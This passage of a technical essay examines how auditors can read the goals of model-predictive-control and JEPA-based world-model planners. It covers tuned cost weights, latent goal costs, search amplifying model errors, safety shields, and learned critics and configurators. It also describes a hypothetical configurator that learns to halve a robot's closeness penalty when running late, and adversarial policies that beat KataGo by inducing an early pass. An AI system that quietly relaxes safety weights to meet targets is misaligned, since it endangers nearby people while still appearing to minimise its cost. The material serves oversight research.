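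In another of their examples, random disturbances kept pushing a state below its lower limit. Learning changed the cost and added a bias to the model, but didn't make the model more accurate overall. When the researchers held the model fixed, learning mostly tightened the written limits, and the result was worse. An auditor therefore can't assume that the constraints in a tuned planner are the limits the designers care about.

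Tuning of this kind is common in current research. In *Cost-Matching Model Predictive Control for Efficient Reinforcement Learning in Humanoid Locomotion*, Cai, Vamvoudakis and colleagues (2026) applied it to a simulated Unitree G1, a commercial humanoid robot. They recorded the robot walking and compared the total cost the planner predicted for the recorded actions with the long-run cost the robot actually incurred. They then adjusted the cost weights and parts of the model to reduce the difference. The terminal weights rose a lot, which compensated for the short horizon. The weights on forceful joint movements also rose, while those on placing the swinging foot accurately fell slightly.

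Tuning lowered the weight on foot placement because, according to Cai and colleagues, strict tracking left the planner too little freedom to keep the whole body balanced. Someone comparing the two sets of weights could mistake this for a sign that the designers cared less about foot placement. After a push, the tuned robot settled 31% sooner than one with hand-tuned weights (0.037 seconds against 0.053), but these are averages over only six trials, and most of the other improvements were between 1% and 7%.

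Nejatbakhsh Esfahani and Mohammadpour Velni (2025), in *Intersection of Reinforcement Learning and Bayesian Optimization for Intelligent Control*, combine reinforcement learning with Bayesian optimization, which builds a statistical model of how performance depends on the parameters and uses it to choose which values to try next. They describe learning with an MPC planner as more interpretable and transparent than learning with a deep neural network. This is fair as a description of the structure, since a reader can at least find the cost function, the model and the constraints. But the learning is meant to change the cost function to compensate for a faulty model, which makes the resulting function a poor guide to anyone's priorities.

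Some planners change their cost function while they run. *Adaptive Model Predictive Control for Ground Vehicles* (2026), a review, describes systems in which a learned policy resets the cost weights Q and R while the vehicle is driving. The policy is trained on rewards for accurate tracking, stability or safety. *Accelerating Reinforcement Learning via MPC Solver-Gradient Guidance for Weights-varying MPC* (2026) is about training such systems faster. An auditor could learn little about the next moment's weights from a printout of the current ones, and so would need the policy that sets them.

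### A car that avoids the middle of its lane

Jain and colleagues provide the clearest evidence that a substitute cost can outperform the intended one. Their simulated car stayed stuck behind a slower vehicle. Their true cost is a weighted sum of terms for speed, collisions, leaving the road and position relative to the lanes. The planner looks 5 steps ahead in tasks that last 15 or 20 steps. They use an evolutionary search to generate 85 candidate costs, then score the drive that results from each one using the true cost.

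They chose three situations in which a planner using the true cost does badly, each for a different reason:

| Situation | Why the true cost fails | What changed in the tuned cost | Reduction in true cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| A slower car is ahead | The benefit of changing lanes comes after the horizon ends | A new penalty for staying in the lane centre | 86% |
| Another car blocks the way to the right lane | The optimizer stops at a nearby, worse plan | A smaller collision penalty and a larger one for distance from the right lane | 24% |
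| A slow car ahead has not yet picked a lane | The planner ignores what it will learn later | A smaller penalty for driving on the lane line and a larger one for missing the target speed | 49% |

In the first situation, the true cost does not depend on which lane the car is in. The penalty for staying in the centre is there only to make the car move out from behind the slower one. A planner with a longer horizon would make that move without the penalty.

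In the second row, the tuned cost has a weaker collision penalty than the true one, which would alarm most safety auditors, but the car behaves better with it. It slows down, lets the other car pass and then merges, which is the better plan under the true cost. The optimizer improves a plan by small adjustments, and the original penalty had kept it from finding this manoeuvre.

The usual remedy for a short horizon is a learned terminal cost. In the first situation, the true cost with a terminal cost added cut the total by 60%, and the tuned cost with a terminal cost added cut it by 80%. Jain and colleagues conclude that tuning and terminal costs complement each other. Tuning improved the result when a terminal cost was already in use, but the tuned cost alone had cut the total by 86%, so it's less clear that adding a terminal cost to it helped.

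They also simulated a crosswind that was missing from the planner's model. After retuning, the car did about as well in all three situations as it had without wind.

A cost tuned on one starting position might work only there, so the researchers tested the tuned costs on 24 new starting positions and speeds. In the first two situations, costs tuned on a single start beat the true cost on the new starts. In the third, costs tuned on fewer than five starts often did worse than the true cost, and consistent improvement required more than five.

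However, all the new starts were variations on the same three scenes. On an empty road, a penalty for staying in the lane centre could make the car drift sideways for no reason, and the weaker collision penalty might matter in traffic that nobody simulated. An auditor could find out whether these problems occur by running the planner, but not from the tuned car's good score on the true cost alone.

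### Automatic tuning

The evolutionary search in the driving study treats the planner as a black box, so it becomes slow when there are many weights. Agrawal and colleagues replace the usual manual tuning with a much faster method for planners whose optimization problem is convex. The KKT conditions determine the planner's action, so differentiating them shows how the action changes with each weight. The method simulates a run, calculates how each weight affected the final performance score through the planner's actions, adjusts all the weights slightly to improve the score, and repeats. It doesn't guarantee the best weights, but it improves performance considerably in the examples.

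One example is a vehicle that has to follow a curved path at a desired speed. The performance measure gives equal weight to squared errors in speed, position and heading. The planner looks only slightly ahead, and its weights on these errors in the next state all started at 1. After tuning, they were 13.07 for speed, 3.82 for heading and 1.12 for position, with a further 3.96 on the position error one step later. The score improved from 3.978 to 0.971 (lower is better). The speed weight is probably so large because the vehicle can change its speed by at most 0.4 metres per second in one step, so a speed error lasts longer and adds more to the total score. Anyone who read the weights as priorities would wrongly conclude that speed mattered far more than staying on the path.

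In the supply-chain example, storage costs the same in every warehouse. The tuned planner penalises stock in one warehouse at 1.44 and in another at 0.64, mainly because the first buys from a more expensive supplier. Profit rose by 22% after tuning.

The investment example shows that tuning can also change what a label means. The planner trades off risk against a list of numbers that investors would call expected returns, which start at their historical averages. Tuning changed the number for a bond fund from 1.003 to 0.999, turning an expected monthly gain of 0.3% into a loss of 0.1%. It lowered the number because the resulting trades scored better on the investor's measure of satisfaction, not because of any new evidence about bonds. That measure improved by about 32% overall.

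Software has made it easy to tune a controller's weights. *Code Generation for Solving and Differentiating through Convex Optimization Problems* (Schaller and Boyd, 2025) presents a free tool that writes the code from a short description of the problem and runs about ten times faster than the earlier general-purpose tool. Such tuning is one of the paper's three examples. An auditor should probably assume that somebody has tuned the weights of any planner in serious use, unless the company can show otherwise.

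### What to ask for

An auditor should first request the performance measure that the company used for tuning, because it is usually closer to the intended goal than the written cost is. But like the reward used to train a policy, this measure describes the training, not the finished system. The system may score well only in the tuning scenarios, so the auditor should request those too.

An auditor needs the model and the horizon to work out what the cost weights do, as the room example shows, and also needs the cost and constraints from before and after tuning. If tuning changed them a lot, the auditor can ask the engineers what fault the change corrects. If they say the horizon was too short or the model inaccurate, the auditor can test this offline, where speed doesn't matter, by running the original cost with a much longer horizon and an accurate simulator as the model. If this slow planner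 behaves like the tuned one, the result supports their explanation. If it doesn't, the tuned cost may contain something else, such as a preference that was in the performance measure but not in the original cost, or a quirk of the tuning scenarios.

For the car, that test would support the lane-centre penalty if the slow planner also changed lanes. The auditor should then try the tuned planner on an empty road.

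### Would a better planner make this unnecessary?

One could reply that all this results from poor engineering, and that with a good enough model and a long enough horizon, designers could write down the cost they mean and leave it unchanged. Gros and Zanon's theorem supports this reply, because the correction disappears when the model is exact. The evaporation plant whose parameters did not change also supports it.

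The two improvements have to come together, though. Here is how much the room planner cools from 10 degrees too warm when all its weights are 1, as the designers intend:

| Horizon | Correct model | Outdated model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 step | 5.0 | 4.0 |
| 2 steps | 6.0 | 6.2 |
| 3 steps | 6.2 | 7.2 |
| Unlimited | 6.2 | 7.8 |

With the correct model, a horizon of three steps is enough. With the outdated model, the planner is almost exactly right at two steps, because the model error and the short horizon nearly cancel, and it gets worse as the horizon grows. Correcting the model can also make the planner worse if the cost stays tuned to the old model. The one-step planner with a weight of 1.789 would then cool by 6.4 degrees instead of 6.2. The error is small here but would not be in the example with the weight of −5.

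Long horizons are also hard to get. *GP--RL--MPC* (2026) says that computing time and growing uncertainty in the predictions limit the horizon in practice, and that terminal costs matter for this reason. Some of the car's problems had nothing to do with the horizon or the model. In the third situation, the planner failed because it committed to a lane without allowing for what it would learn later, and a longer plan of the same kind would have the same flaw.

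A more basic objection is that the most accurate model may not lead to the best decisions. *All AI Models are Wrong, but Some are Optimal* (Anand, Sawant and colleagues, 2025) proves this for systems with random behaviour, and *Optimality Conditions for Model Predictive Control* (2024) reaches a similar conclusion for MPC. Most models predict an average outcome. Suppose a planner trades the energy in a battery, and running out incurs a large penalty. If the model predicts only the average demand, the planner has no reason to keep a reserve, even though demand will exceed the average about half the time.

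Anand and colleagues also identify problems where an ordinary fitted model is good enough. These include the linear-quadratic regulator and tasks that keep a smooth system close to a target, where the system ends up in a narrow range of states. The reply is therefore strongest for thermostats and similar controllers, and much weaker when costs or dynamics change abruptly, as when a robot's foot hits the ground.

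For the harder cases, they propose tuning the model instead of the cost. This would keep the cost readable, but the predictions would then contain the compensation. For instance, the one-step room planner can keep its intended weight of 1 if its model is x' = 1.236x + u. It then predicts that a room 10 degrees too warm will drift to 12.4 degrees too warm if nothing is done, so it cools by the right amount, 6.2 degrees. It also predicts that the room will still be 6.2 degrees too warm afterwards, when it will actually be 3.8 degrees too warm. Vendrov hoped that people could check a planner's predicted states before it acts, but with this model they would be checking forecasts that the engineers had deliberately made wrong.

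It would be better to keep the compensation separate and label it. Engineers could tune the one-step planner once with an accurate simulator as its model, which gives a weight of 1.618, and again with the model it will really use, which gives 1.789. They could then write the weight in the file as the sum of 1 for discomfort, 0.618 for everything beyond the horizon and 0.171 for model error. The planner would behave exactly as before, and an auditor could read the first number as what the designers want.

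## Costs written in a learned representation

An engineer can split the room planner's weight into labelled parts because the weight multiplies a temperature error, a quantity everyone understands. Planners that work from camera images often have no such quantity. A neural network turns each image into a list of numbers, called a latent, and the cost function compares two latents. A reader may learn much less from this formula than from the room planner's, even if it is just as short.

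### How a JEPA planner works

The best-studied examples use a joint-embedding predictive architecture (JEPA), the kind of world model that LeCun proposes. An encoder f turns an image x into a latent z = f(x). A predictor g takes a latent and an action and predicts the next latent. Training adjusts both networks to shrink

‖g(f(x), a) − f(x′)‖²

where x′ is the image that followed action a, and ‖ ‖² means the sum of the squared entries of a list. Because the target is a latent, the network doesn't have to forecast every pixel.

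This training problem has a trivial solution, much like the zero objective in inverse optimization. If the encoder gives the same list of numbers for every image, the prediction is always perfect. JEPA training therefore has to prevent this collapse. LeWorldModel (LeWM), a small system from 2026 that LeCun co-developed, adds a term called SIGReg, which pushes the distribution of latents towards a standard bell curve in every direction.

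To give the planner a task, a user supplies a goal image, such as a picture of a cube in the right place. The planner encodes the current view and the goal image, predicts the latents that each candidate action sequence would lead to, and picks the sequence with the lowest cost:

C(a₀, …, aₜ₋₁) = ‖ẑₜ − z_g‖²

Here ẑₜ is the last predicted latent and z_g is the latent of the goal image. *Latent Projection for Latent Planning* (Jang and Ryoo, 2026) describes LeWM's planner the same way but omits the square, which doesn't affect the ranking. The usual search method draws a few hundred random action sequences, keeps the tenth with the lowest cost, draws new ones similar to those, and repeats.

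Meta's V-JEPA 2 is a larger system whose encoder learned from video. For planning, its developers froze the encoder and trained a predictor that takes actions into account. The cost is the sum of absolute, not squared, differences between the latents. *VJEPA* (2026), an unrelated paper despite its name, reports that pretraining on internet video followed by this kind of light extra training lets robots manipulate objects without practising the task. *Beyond a single latent space* (September 2026) proposes a model with two latents for longer plans. Many of the 2026 studies of what goes wrong use LeWM, whose trained networks are public.

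### The same formula with two encoders

An auditor can read the whole of C in a few seconds. It has no tunable weights, and anyone can look at the goal image. But an image of a cube in the right place also shows the lighting, the table and the robot's arm, and the encoder, rather than the formula, determines which of these matter.

Suppose a latent had only two numbers. Encoder A outputs the cube's position in centimetres and a tenth of the image's brightness. Encoder B outputs a tenth of the position and the full brightness. One plan leaves the cube 1 cm from the goal, but the arm's shadow makes the image 5 units darker than the goal image. Another plan leaves the cube 4 cm away with no shadow.

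| | Cost with encoder A | Cost with encoder B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 cm away, with a shadow | 1² + 0.5² = 1.25 | 0.1² + 5² = 25.01 |
| 4 cm away, no shadow | 4² = 16 | 0.4² = 0.16 |

The two files contain the same cost function, but the planner moves the cube close to the goal with encoder A and avoids the shadow with encoder B. LeWM's latents have 192 numbers, and nothing in its training makes any one of them represent only position or only brightness.

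*Stuck in Place* (Lee, Lee and Choi, 2026) reports a similar result with a simulated agent that pushes a block to a goal position and angle. Colouring the block red, which the encoder had not seen in training, cut the success rate from 64% to 11%. A linear formula for recovering the block's angle from the latents explained 95% of the variation in angle on ordinary images, but only 49% with the red block. The planner was still minimising the same cost formula, but that cost now reflected the block's angle much less accurately.

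The formula alone shows that C depends only on the last prediction, so an event along the way adds to C only if it leaves a trace in the final image. If the robot bumps into someone and the last frame still looks like the goal, the bump adds nothing to C. Some planners also score the intermediate frames. The one that Lee and colleagues studied puts about half of the weight on the last frame and 3% on the first, but it still scores each frame by its resemblance to the goal image.

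### Predicted cost and actual cost

A planner of this kind can pick a bad plan because it predicts the wrong latent, or because its objective would assign the wrong cost even to the right latent. *When Do Better Visual World Models Make Better Plans?* (2026) describes a way to distinguish these errors. At each state, the method runs 128 of the planner's final candidates in a simulator, encodes the actual outcomes, and identifies which candidate the planner would have chosen with perfect predictions. If that candidate's physical outcome is nearly as good as the best candidate's, the error came from the predictions, and otherwise it came from the objective.

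Zeng, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *PhyLatent*, made the same comparison for individual decisions by LeWM in a task where a robot arm moves a cube. In failed runs, they restored the simulator to the moment of the decision and carried out both the planner's choice and an alternative that its search had considered and dropped.

| Case | Plan | Predicted cost | Cost of the outcome reached | Result |
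|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Chosen | not reported | 207 | Failed, cube 10.0 cm from the goal |
| 1 | Alternative | not reported | 345 | Succeeded, cube 1.5 cm from the goal |
| 2 | Chosen | 2.9 | 227 | Failed |
| 2 | Alternative | 55 | 81 | Succeeded |

In case 1, the encoder places the failed outcome closer to the goal image than the successful one, so a perfect predictor would not have helped. In case 2, the encoder ranks the two outcomes correctly, but the predictor reverses that ranking. The chosen plan's real cost was about 79 times its predicted cost. In another case, Zeng and colleagues changed only the colours and brightness of the scene. The run failed, but it succeeded when they restored the original appearance for just the first planning step.

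Zeng and colleagues picked these cases by hand, so the cases don't show how common each fault is. To measure that, they compared thousands of pairs of scenes with a reference scene. One scene in each pair was among the physically closest quarter and the other among the furthest quarter. In the cube task, LeWM's encoder placed the far scene at least as close as the near one 45.5% of the time, where chance would give 50%. The test counts the positions of the arm and gripper as well as the cube's, and it covers scenes from throughout the task. LeWM still reached the goal in 70% of 600 runs, so its distances are presumably more reliable in the comparisons the planner makes.

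With extra training, including supervision from the simulator's true physical state, this error rate fell to 32.8% and success rose to 82%. Leaving out one part of the extra training lowered the error rate further, to 28.9%, but also lowered success to 79%. For an auditor, then, a better score on a test of the representation doesn't prove that the plans are better.

Ranking is hardest among the plans a model rates best, which are the ones a planner is most likely to choose. *D-JEPA* (2026) audited two models from 96 starting positions and found that each ranked a failing plan above an available successful one in eight of them. Among the four plans to which a model assigned the lowest costs, the rank correlation between predicted and actual cost was below 0.13, so their order was close to random. *When Low Prediction Error Misleads Planning* (2026) explains that low training error doesn't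 prevent this because training rewards a model for matching futures that occurred, whereas a planner has to compare futures that mostly never will.

### Planners that stop moving

Lee and colleagues studied whole runs, using a different family of JEPA models and a planner that starts each search from the unused part of its previous plan and improves it in small steps. In 12 of their 15 block-pushing settings, at least 96% of failures were stalls, in which the block stayed where it was over a long stretch of the run. In most of these settings, the model wrongly predicted progress at every step of the stall.

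For 101 stalls in two of the settings, they scored the planner's own plan against 51 simple plans, each of which moves in a straight line and then waits, and 8 plans from fresh searches. They computed every cost twice, once from the model's predictions and once from simulated images of what would really happen. This let them sort the stalls by cause:

- **Objective traps.** No simple plan lowers the true latent cost by even 5% compared with staying put. These made up 45% of the stalls with a T-shaped block.
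- **Misranked plans.** A simple plan would lower the true cost, but the model rates staying as cheaper. These made up the rest.
- **Search failures.** The model rates a better plan as cheaper, but the search misses it. There were none.

The first two causes overlap, because in nearly all the traps the model also underestimated the cost of staying. The simple plans differ from the expert movements in the training data, so the share of misranked plans may be too high.

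The search still contributed to the stalls. The agent would move away, return to the same state, and start the next search from nearly the same plan. When Lee and colleagues started each search from a random plan instead, with the same model and cost function, success with the T-shaped block rose from 53% to 66%. An auditor who has the cost function and the world model but doesn't know how the search begins could therefore predict the agent's behavior incorrectly.

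In a maze task, the fault was more clearly in the objective. The model predicted the cost of staying put to within about 1%, but the agent still stopped. At least 93% of these stops were traps, where the simple plans that brought the agent closer to the goal raised the cost even with perfect predictions. An observer might conclude that the agent was supposed to wait there. Waiting did have the lowest written cost of the plans that Lee and colleagues tried at that spot, but the user had asked for something else.

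### Changing only the cost

If the raw distance is the problem, replacing it should help even when everything else stays the same. Jang and Ryoo tested this with LeWM. They argue that SIGReg adds noise to the distance because it enforces the same spread in all 192 directions, so directions with nothing to encode fill with noise. The distance formula then weights those directions as heavily as the useful ones.

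The remedy is to fit a matrix A that predicts the next latent from the current one. The new cost measures distance only along the k directions in which this prediction is most certain. The encoder, the predictor and the search are unchanged.

When the system planned ten steps ahead, the new cost raised its success rate from 42.0% to 96.7% in a U-shaped maze, from 60.0% to 96.7% in a task with two rooms, and by 15.3 points in a larger maze. These figures come from 50 test runs per task, but differences this large are unlikely to be luck. The new cost made little difference on the two tasks that involve pushing or moving an object, or on one where an arm reaches for a target. Jang and Ryoo note that a better cost can't make up for missing information or bad predictions.

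In a control experiment, a small set of randomly chosen directions worked about as well as all 192 on most tasks. Much of what the original formula measured was therefore irrelevant to those tasks, and nobody could have seen this by reading the formula.

Walls remain a problem even when noise is removed. A ball just across a wall from the goal looks close to it in a picture but may have a long way to travel. Mylonas and Spyropoulos (2026), in *Learning Latent Goal Costs for Visual World-Model Planning with an Expanding Curriculum*, demonstrated this without a world model. They drew the ball at every legal position, encoded each picture, and plotted the distance between its latent and the goal's. The resulting map was usually sensible close to the goal, but further away it often favoured positions on the wrong side of the wall.

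*JEPA-Shield* (Kim, Yuceel and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar pattern in simulated parking. LeWM reached a goal given as an image in at least 97% of runs when the goal was about a metre away, but in at most 21% when it was 4 metres away. The runs at different distances used different routes, so distance may not be the only reason for the drop.

Mylonas and Spyropoulos then trained a small network to adjust the latents before the planner compares them. It learned mainly from successful runs, in which later images should usually have a lower cost than earlier ones. Training began with runs that started near the goal and gradually added more distant starts. Success rose from 27 to 49 out of 50 runs in the task with a wall and a doorway, and from 82% to 96% in a maze. In rooms where the wall and door had moved, the ranking of positions by cost agreed with the ranking by walking distance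 86% of the time, up from 72%.

In *Value-Guided Action Planning with JEPA World Models*, Destrade, Bounou and colleagues (2026), including LeCun, build the correction into the encoder. They train it so that the distance between two latents approximates a value function, here a discounted count of the steps needed to get from one state to the other. In the best version, the distance from A to B can differ from the distance from B to A. Compared with the better of two encoders trained by prediction, this version raised success from 55% to 71% in a walled room with small steps, from 89% to 96% with larger steps, and from 54% to 63% in mazes.

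These learned costs make up for a short horizon, as the lane-centre penalty did for the simulated car, but they are harder to explain. "Make the view look like this picture" is vague but understandable. After training, a low cost means roughly "this resembles what came later in successful runs", so an auditor also needs to know which runs those were.

### Why search makes errors worse

A model can be accurate on average and still be badly wrong about the plan that the planner picks. Suppose 300 candidate plans each have a true cost of 100, and the model's estimate of each is off by a random amount with a standard deviation of 10. The lowest estimate will be about 71. With only 10 candidates, it would be about 85. The chosen plan's true cost is 100 in both cases, so searching more plans only makes the error in its estimate larger.

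Real planners do worse than this because their errors aren't independent. Similar plans tend to have similar errors, and after each round the search draws new candidates close to the plans that scored best. If those plans scored well because of an error, the search moves further into the region where the model is wrong.

*Latent Energy Action Planning with World Models* (Pham and Bera, 2026) gives a block-pushing example of this. The expert's recorded actions had a predicted cost of 4.75. LeWM's search found a plan with a predicted cost of 4.40, but the plan's largest action was 2.32 times as big as the expert's. The training data would have contained little information about the effects of such actions.

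This complicates one of the tests in the offline audit. If a planner with a latent cost chooses differently after a longer search, the first search may have been too short, or the longer one may have found a bigger error. The auditor has to run both plans in a simulator to find out which.

Pham and Bera's remedy is to decode the last two predicted latents into physical quantities and add a penalty to the planner's cost if these differ from the goal's. Average success over four tasks rose from 77.5% to 94.8%, but that gain is for the complete system, in which they also replaced the search algorithm, started the search from a guess based on expert data, and kept actions within a permitted range. The penalty also makes part of the cost readable, since it is in physical units. But the decoder works from the same predicted latents, so if the predictor wrongly forecasts a success, the decoder may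 well output quantities that match the goal's.

### What the theory guarantees

Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *A Generalization Theory for JEPA-Based World Models*, prove a limit on how much planning can suffer from training error. Regret here means how much less likely the chosen plan is to reach the goal than the best plan. For a plan of T steps,

regret ≤ 2T × c × √R

where R is the training error for the worst action. The constant c depends on how common the goal is in the data compared with the starting state. If all states are equally common, c is 1. If the goal is a hundred times as common as the start, c is at least 10.

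With c = 1 and five steps, R has to be below 0.0001 to guarantee a regret of at most 0.1. With ten steps, it has to be below a quarter of that. If R is above 0.01, the bound for five steps exceeds 1, which is uninformative because no probability can fall by more than 1. The proof also assumes that each action has exactly one possible result, and it uses a different term from LeWM's to prevent collapse.

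The result in *A Control Theory of Predictability in Latent World Models* (2026) seems less hopeful. The paper proves that regret depends on the gap between the predicted and true cost of the plan the planner chooses, and that average prediction error on the training data doesn't limit this gap once the actions lead away from that data. The two results seem compatible, because Cui and colleagues' R covers every action the planner might take, while a developer normally measures error only on recorded actions.

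Both results concern how well the planner reaches its goal, not whether latent distance corresponds to anything physical. *When Does LeJEPA Learn a World Model?* (Klindt, LeCun and Balestriero, 2026) gives a condition under which it does. LeJEPA is the training recipe behind LeWM, without the predictor. The condition assumes that the world consists of independent hidden variables, such as positions and brightness, each with a bell-curve distribution. It also assumes that each variable moves from one frame to the next by the same linear rule plus noise, and that the latent has exactly as many numbers as there are variables. If training succeeds perfectly, the latent is a rotation or mirror image of the true variables. Neither changes distances, so the distance between two latents equals the distance between the two states. Klindt and colleagues also prove that no other distribution gives this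 guarantee within a broader class of worlds with independent variables and additive noise.

They also bound the error when training is slightly imperfect. If consecutive frames have a correlation of 0.9 and the training loss is 0.01 above its minimum, the latent's average squared error is at most about 0.06, where 1 is the variance of a single variable. With a correlation of 0.99 and the same excess loss, the limit rises to 0.76, because a distorted encoder has nearly the same loss as a good one when consecutive frames are nearly identical.

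Real tasks break the condition. The position of a ball in a walled room doesn't follow a bell curve, and LeWM uses 192 numbers even for a task where only the agent's two-dimensional position matters. Even when the condition holds, the distance may not measure what a user cares about. Training scales every variable to the same spread. If a cube's position typically varies by 10 cm and a lamp's brightness by 20 units, a cube 10 cm out of place adds as much to the distance as a lamp 20 units too bright. The distance is also measured in a straight line, even when a wall is in the way.

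The goal cost is also symmetric. It is the same in both directions between two states, but many real changes are harder to undo than to make. For example, a robot can break a glass by knocking it off a table but can't put it back together. Arnez and Gomez-Villa (2026), in *The SIGReg Objective as Variational Free Energy*, point out that this mismatch limits when the goal cost can represent the effort needed to reach the goal.

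### Guardrails

LeCun's promise of safety by construction depends on guardrails that the planner can evaluate. A rule such as "keep half a metre away from people" needs a distance in metres, which a latent doesn't directly contain. A developer can train a network to estimate it from the latents, but then the guardrail inherits the errors of both the estimate and the predicted latents.

Kim and colleagues gave a LeWM-based planner a network that estimates clearance from obstacles, and a large penalty for plans with negative clearance. They tested it on 96 simulated parking tasks in each of three settings, and counted a run as unsafe if the vehicle hit something, left the permitted area, or folded its trailer against the tractor. Despite the penalty, 36.5% of runs were unsafe with a car, 41.7% with a tractor and trailer, and 12.5% with a car in a photorealistic scene.

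Their own system, JEPA-Shield, predicts in latent space but checks constraints in physical space. One network translates the predicted latents into the vehicle's movements, and another marks the unsafe areas in the current image. The system then allows for error in the predicted movements by conformal calibration, which works as follows:

1. Take 1,000 recorded drives that the networks have not trained on, and predict the movement in each.
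2. For each drive, note the largest error at any step, measured relative to the errors that are normal for that step and quantity.
3. Put the 1,000 scores in order and take the 951st.
4. Draw a margin of that relative size around every new predicted path. The result is a tube that widens where errors are usually larger.

The planner keeps a plan only if every position in the tube is safe and the vehicle could still brake to a safe stop. When a longer plan fails this check, the planner falls back on the last part that passed, followed by braking.

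The whole real path is guaranteed at least a 95% chance of staying inside the tube. The guarantee assumes nothing about how the errors are distributed, but it requires the new drive to be exchangeable with the recorded ones, meaning roughly that it could have come from the same batch. This requirement is the weak point, because the recorded drives used the actions of experts and ordinary controllers, whereas the planner picks its plan from hundreds of candidates based on how good the predicted outcomes look. Kim and colleagues say that the guarantee doesn't cover all the candidates at once, and that it applies to the chosen plan only if that plan is exchangeable too.

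The safety guarantee also holds only for a plan that the vehicle carries out without replanning, and only at the end of each 0.2-second block of actions. A safe braking plan has to exist at the start. The calibration covers only errors in the predicted movement, so the guarantee doesn't apply if the second network misses an obstacle. The 95% probability is for a single plan. Over 20 independent plans, the chance of staying inside every tube could be as low as 36%, although leaving a tube doesn't necessarily mean hitting anything.

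The measured results are much better than that:

| | Car | Tractor and trailer | Photorealistic car |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success with the full system | 84.4% | 82.3% | 99.0% |
| Success without the error margin | 78.1% | 72.9% | 97.9% |
| Success without the shield | 75.0% | 60.4% | 84.4% |

None of the full system's 288 runs were unsafe. Without the error margin, some runs in the first two settings were unsafe, and without the shield, 34.4% of the tractor-and-trailer runs were. The full system's true rate of unsafe runs is therefore probably below about 1% for tasks like these, which were all simulated with stationary obstacles.

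An auditor may find it more useful that the constraints are readable. A person can check the tube, the marked obstacles and the required clearance against the real scene. The cost that draws the vehicle towards its parking space is also readable, because Kim and colleagues wrote it in terms of position and heading instead of a goal image.

### What a reader can check today

A reader who has only the file can tell which latents the cost compares, how it weights the predicted frames, how the search starts, and whether any constraint is in physical units. With the encoder as well, the reader can repeat Mylonas and Spyropoulos's test by rendering the scene with the object in many known positions and checking whether the cost falls along the route the robot would have to take. The test requires no planning, so if the cost doesn't fall along that route, the world model can't be the cause.

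It also helps to test whether a simple formula can recover the important variables from the latents, as Lee and colleagues did with the block's angle. Failure is a serious warning, but success is weaker evidence than it looks, because a variable can be present in the latent and hardly affect the cost. Encoder B encodes the cube's position perfectly, yet being a centimetre out of place adds only a hundredth as much to the cost as being one unit too dark. The auditor can measure a variable's influence by changing only that variable in the rendered scene and seeing how much the cost changes. The same test with colours, shadows and backgrounds shows what the planner might pursue by accident.

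The predictor needs its own test on plans that the planner's search has selected, because random plans would miss the errors that search finds. For each selected plan and some close rivals, the auditor records the predicted cost, runs the plan in a simulator, and encodes the result. Any guardrail with a statistical guarantee should also be recalibrated on plans selected by the search.

All of these are samples of the latent cost. Anyone can calculate by hand the cost that the room planner's formula assigns to a room that is 40 degrees too warm, even if no room has ever been that hot. A reader who has every parameter of the encoder still has to obtain a picture of a new scene and run it through the network to find out what cost the scene gets.

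## Goals carried by learned parts and by systems with no written objective

An auditor knows to examine the encoder of a latent cost because it is part of the cost function. Other trained parts influence a planner's choices from outside the cost function, and the argument for reading goals from a written objective depends on these parts having no goals of their own. In LeCun's design, three such parts could have them: the critic, which estimates the cost beyond the horizon; a trained policy, which can suggest plans for the search to start from; and the configurator, which sets the cost weights for each task.

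### How a part outside the cost function can decide

Suppose the hospital robot can reach a ward by the north lift or the south lift. Its planner calculates the written cost for the next 20 seconds and relies on the critic to estimate the cost of the rest of the trip. Neither route passes close to anyone, so the written cost is 20 points for each. The critic estimates the remaining cost at 40 points by the north lift and 70 by the south, so the robot goes north. If engineers trained the critic during a month when the south lift was slow, the true remaining cost by the south lift may now be 30. The robot will then keep avoiding the south lift because of the critic's outdated estimate, which doesn't appear in the written cost function.

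An auditor can check whether the critic is responsible by lengthening the horizon to cover the whole trip, which takes the critic out of the decision. Retraining the critic on recent trips would then show whether it was merely out of date. Some of those trips have to use the south lift, which the robot won't do on its own. If the robot still avoids the lift after retraining, the critic has probably learned from something other than the written cost.

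A proposal policy has a different kind of influence, because a search can't choose a plan that it never considers. Many game-playing programs decide which move to examine next by giving each one the score

Q + c × P × √N / (1 + n)

where Q is the average estimated result of the move so far, P is the probability that the policy gives it, N is the number of times the search has visited the position, n is the number of times it has tried this move, and c is a constant. Take c = 1, and suppose one move looks excellent (Q = 0.9, P = 0.5) but actually loses. The only move that saves the game has P = 0.001, and the search assigns untried moves a Q of 0.5. If the estimate for the bad move stays at 0.9, the search first tries the saving move after about 160,000 visits. With P = 0.01 it would take about 1,700. A low enough P works like a constraint that nobody wrote down. To find such cases, the auditor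 can replace the policy's suggestions with random ones and see whether cheaper plans turn up.

The configurator can change the robot's route just by changing the weights. If engineers trained the configurator to maximise deliveries per shift, it might learn to halve the penalty for closeness whenever the robot is running late. The robot would then take a 20-second route past a patient instead of the 60-second detour it would take with the usual weights. Each action would still have the lowest cost under the weights in force, so a check that the planner minimises its cost would find nothing wrong.

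Engineers can limit the damage by bounding the weights. If the weight on each second stays at 1 and the closeness penalty must stay between 30 and 80, the robot will take any detour that adds less than 30 seconds, whatever the configurator has learned. It is hard to predict much more than this about a configurator, because LeCun left open how it would learn. Critics and proposal policies are easier to study because game-playing programs have used both for years.

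### KataGo

KataGo is the strongest open-source program for Go, a board game in which two players place stones to surround territory. It is close to an ideal case for reading a planner's goal, because its stated objective is to win, its dynamics model is the exact rules of the game, and it runs a search at every move.

KataGo's learned part is a neural network with two outputs. The policy head suggests moves, and the value head is a critic that estimates the chance of winning from a position. KataGo learns by playing against itself, and training adjusts the policy head to imitate the result of the search and the value head to predict who wins. The stated objective scores only finished games. For most of the game, every line of play that the search examines ends in an unfinished position, so the search can compare these lines only by the value head's estimates.

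Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained opponents solely to beat KataGo. The first won 99.9% of games against KataGo playing without search, and its training used 0.13% as much computing power as KataGo's. It won by getting KataGo to pass too early. Under the rules that KataGo was trained and set to use, a player gets no points for territory that still contains enemy stones. KataGo passed with enemy stones still in its territory, the opponent passed too, and the game ended with KataGo behind.

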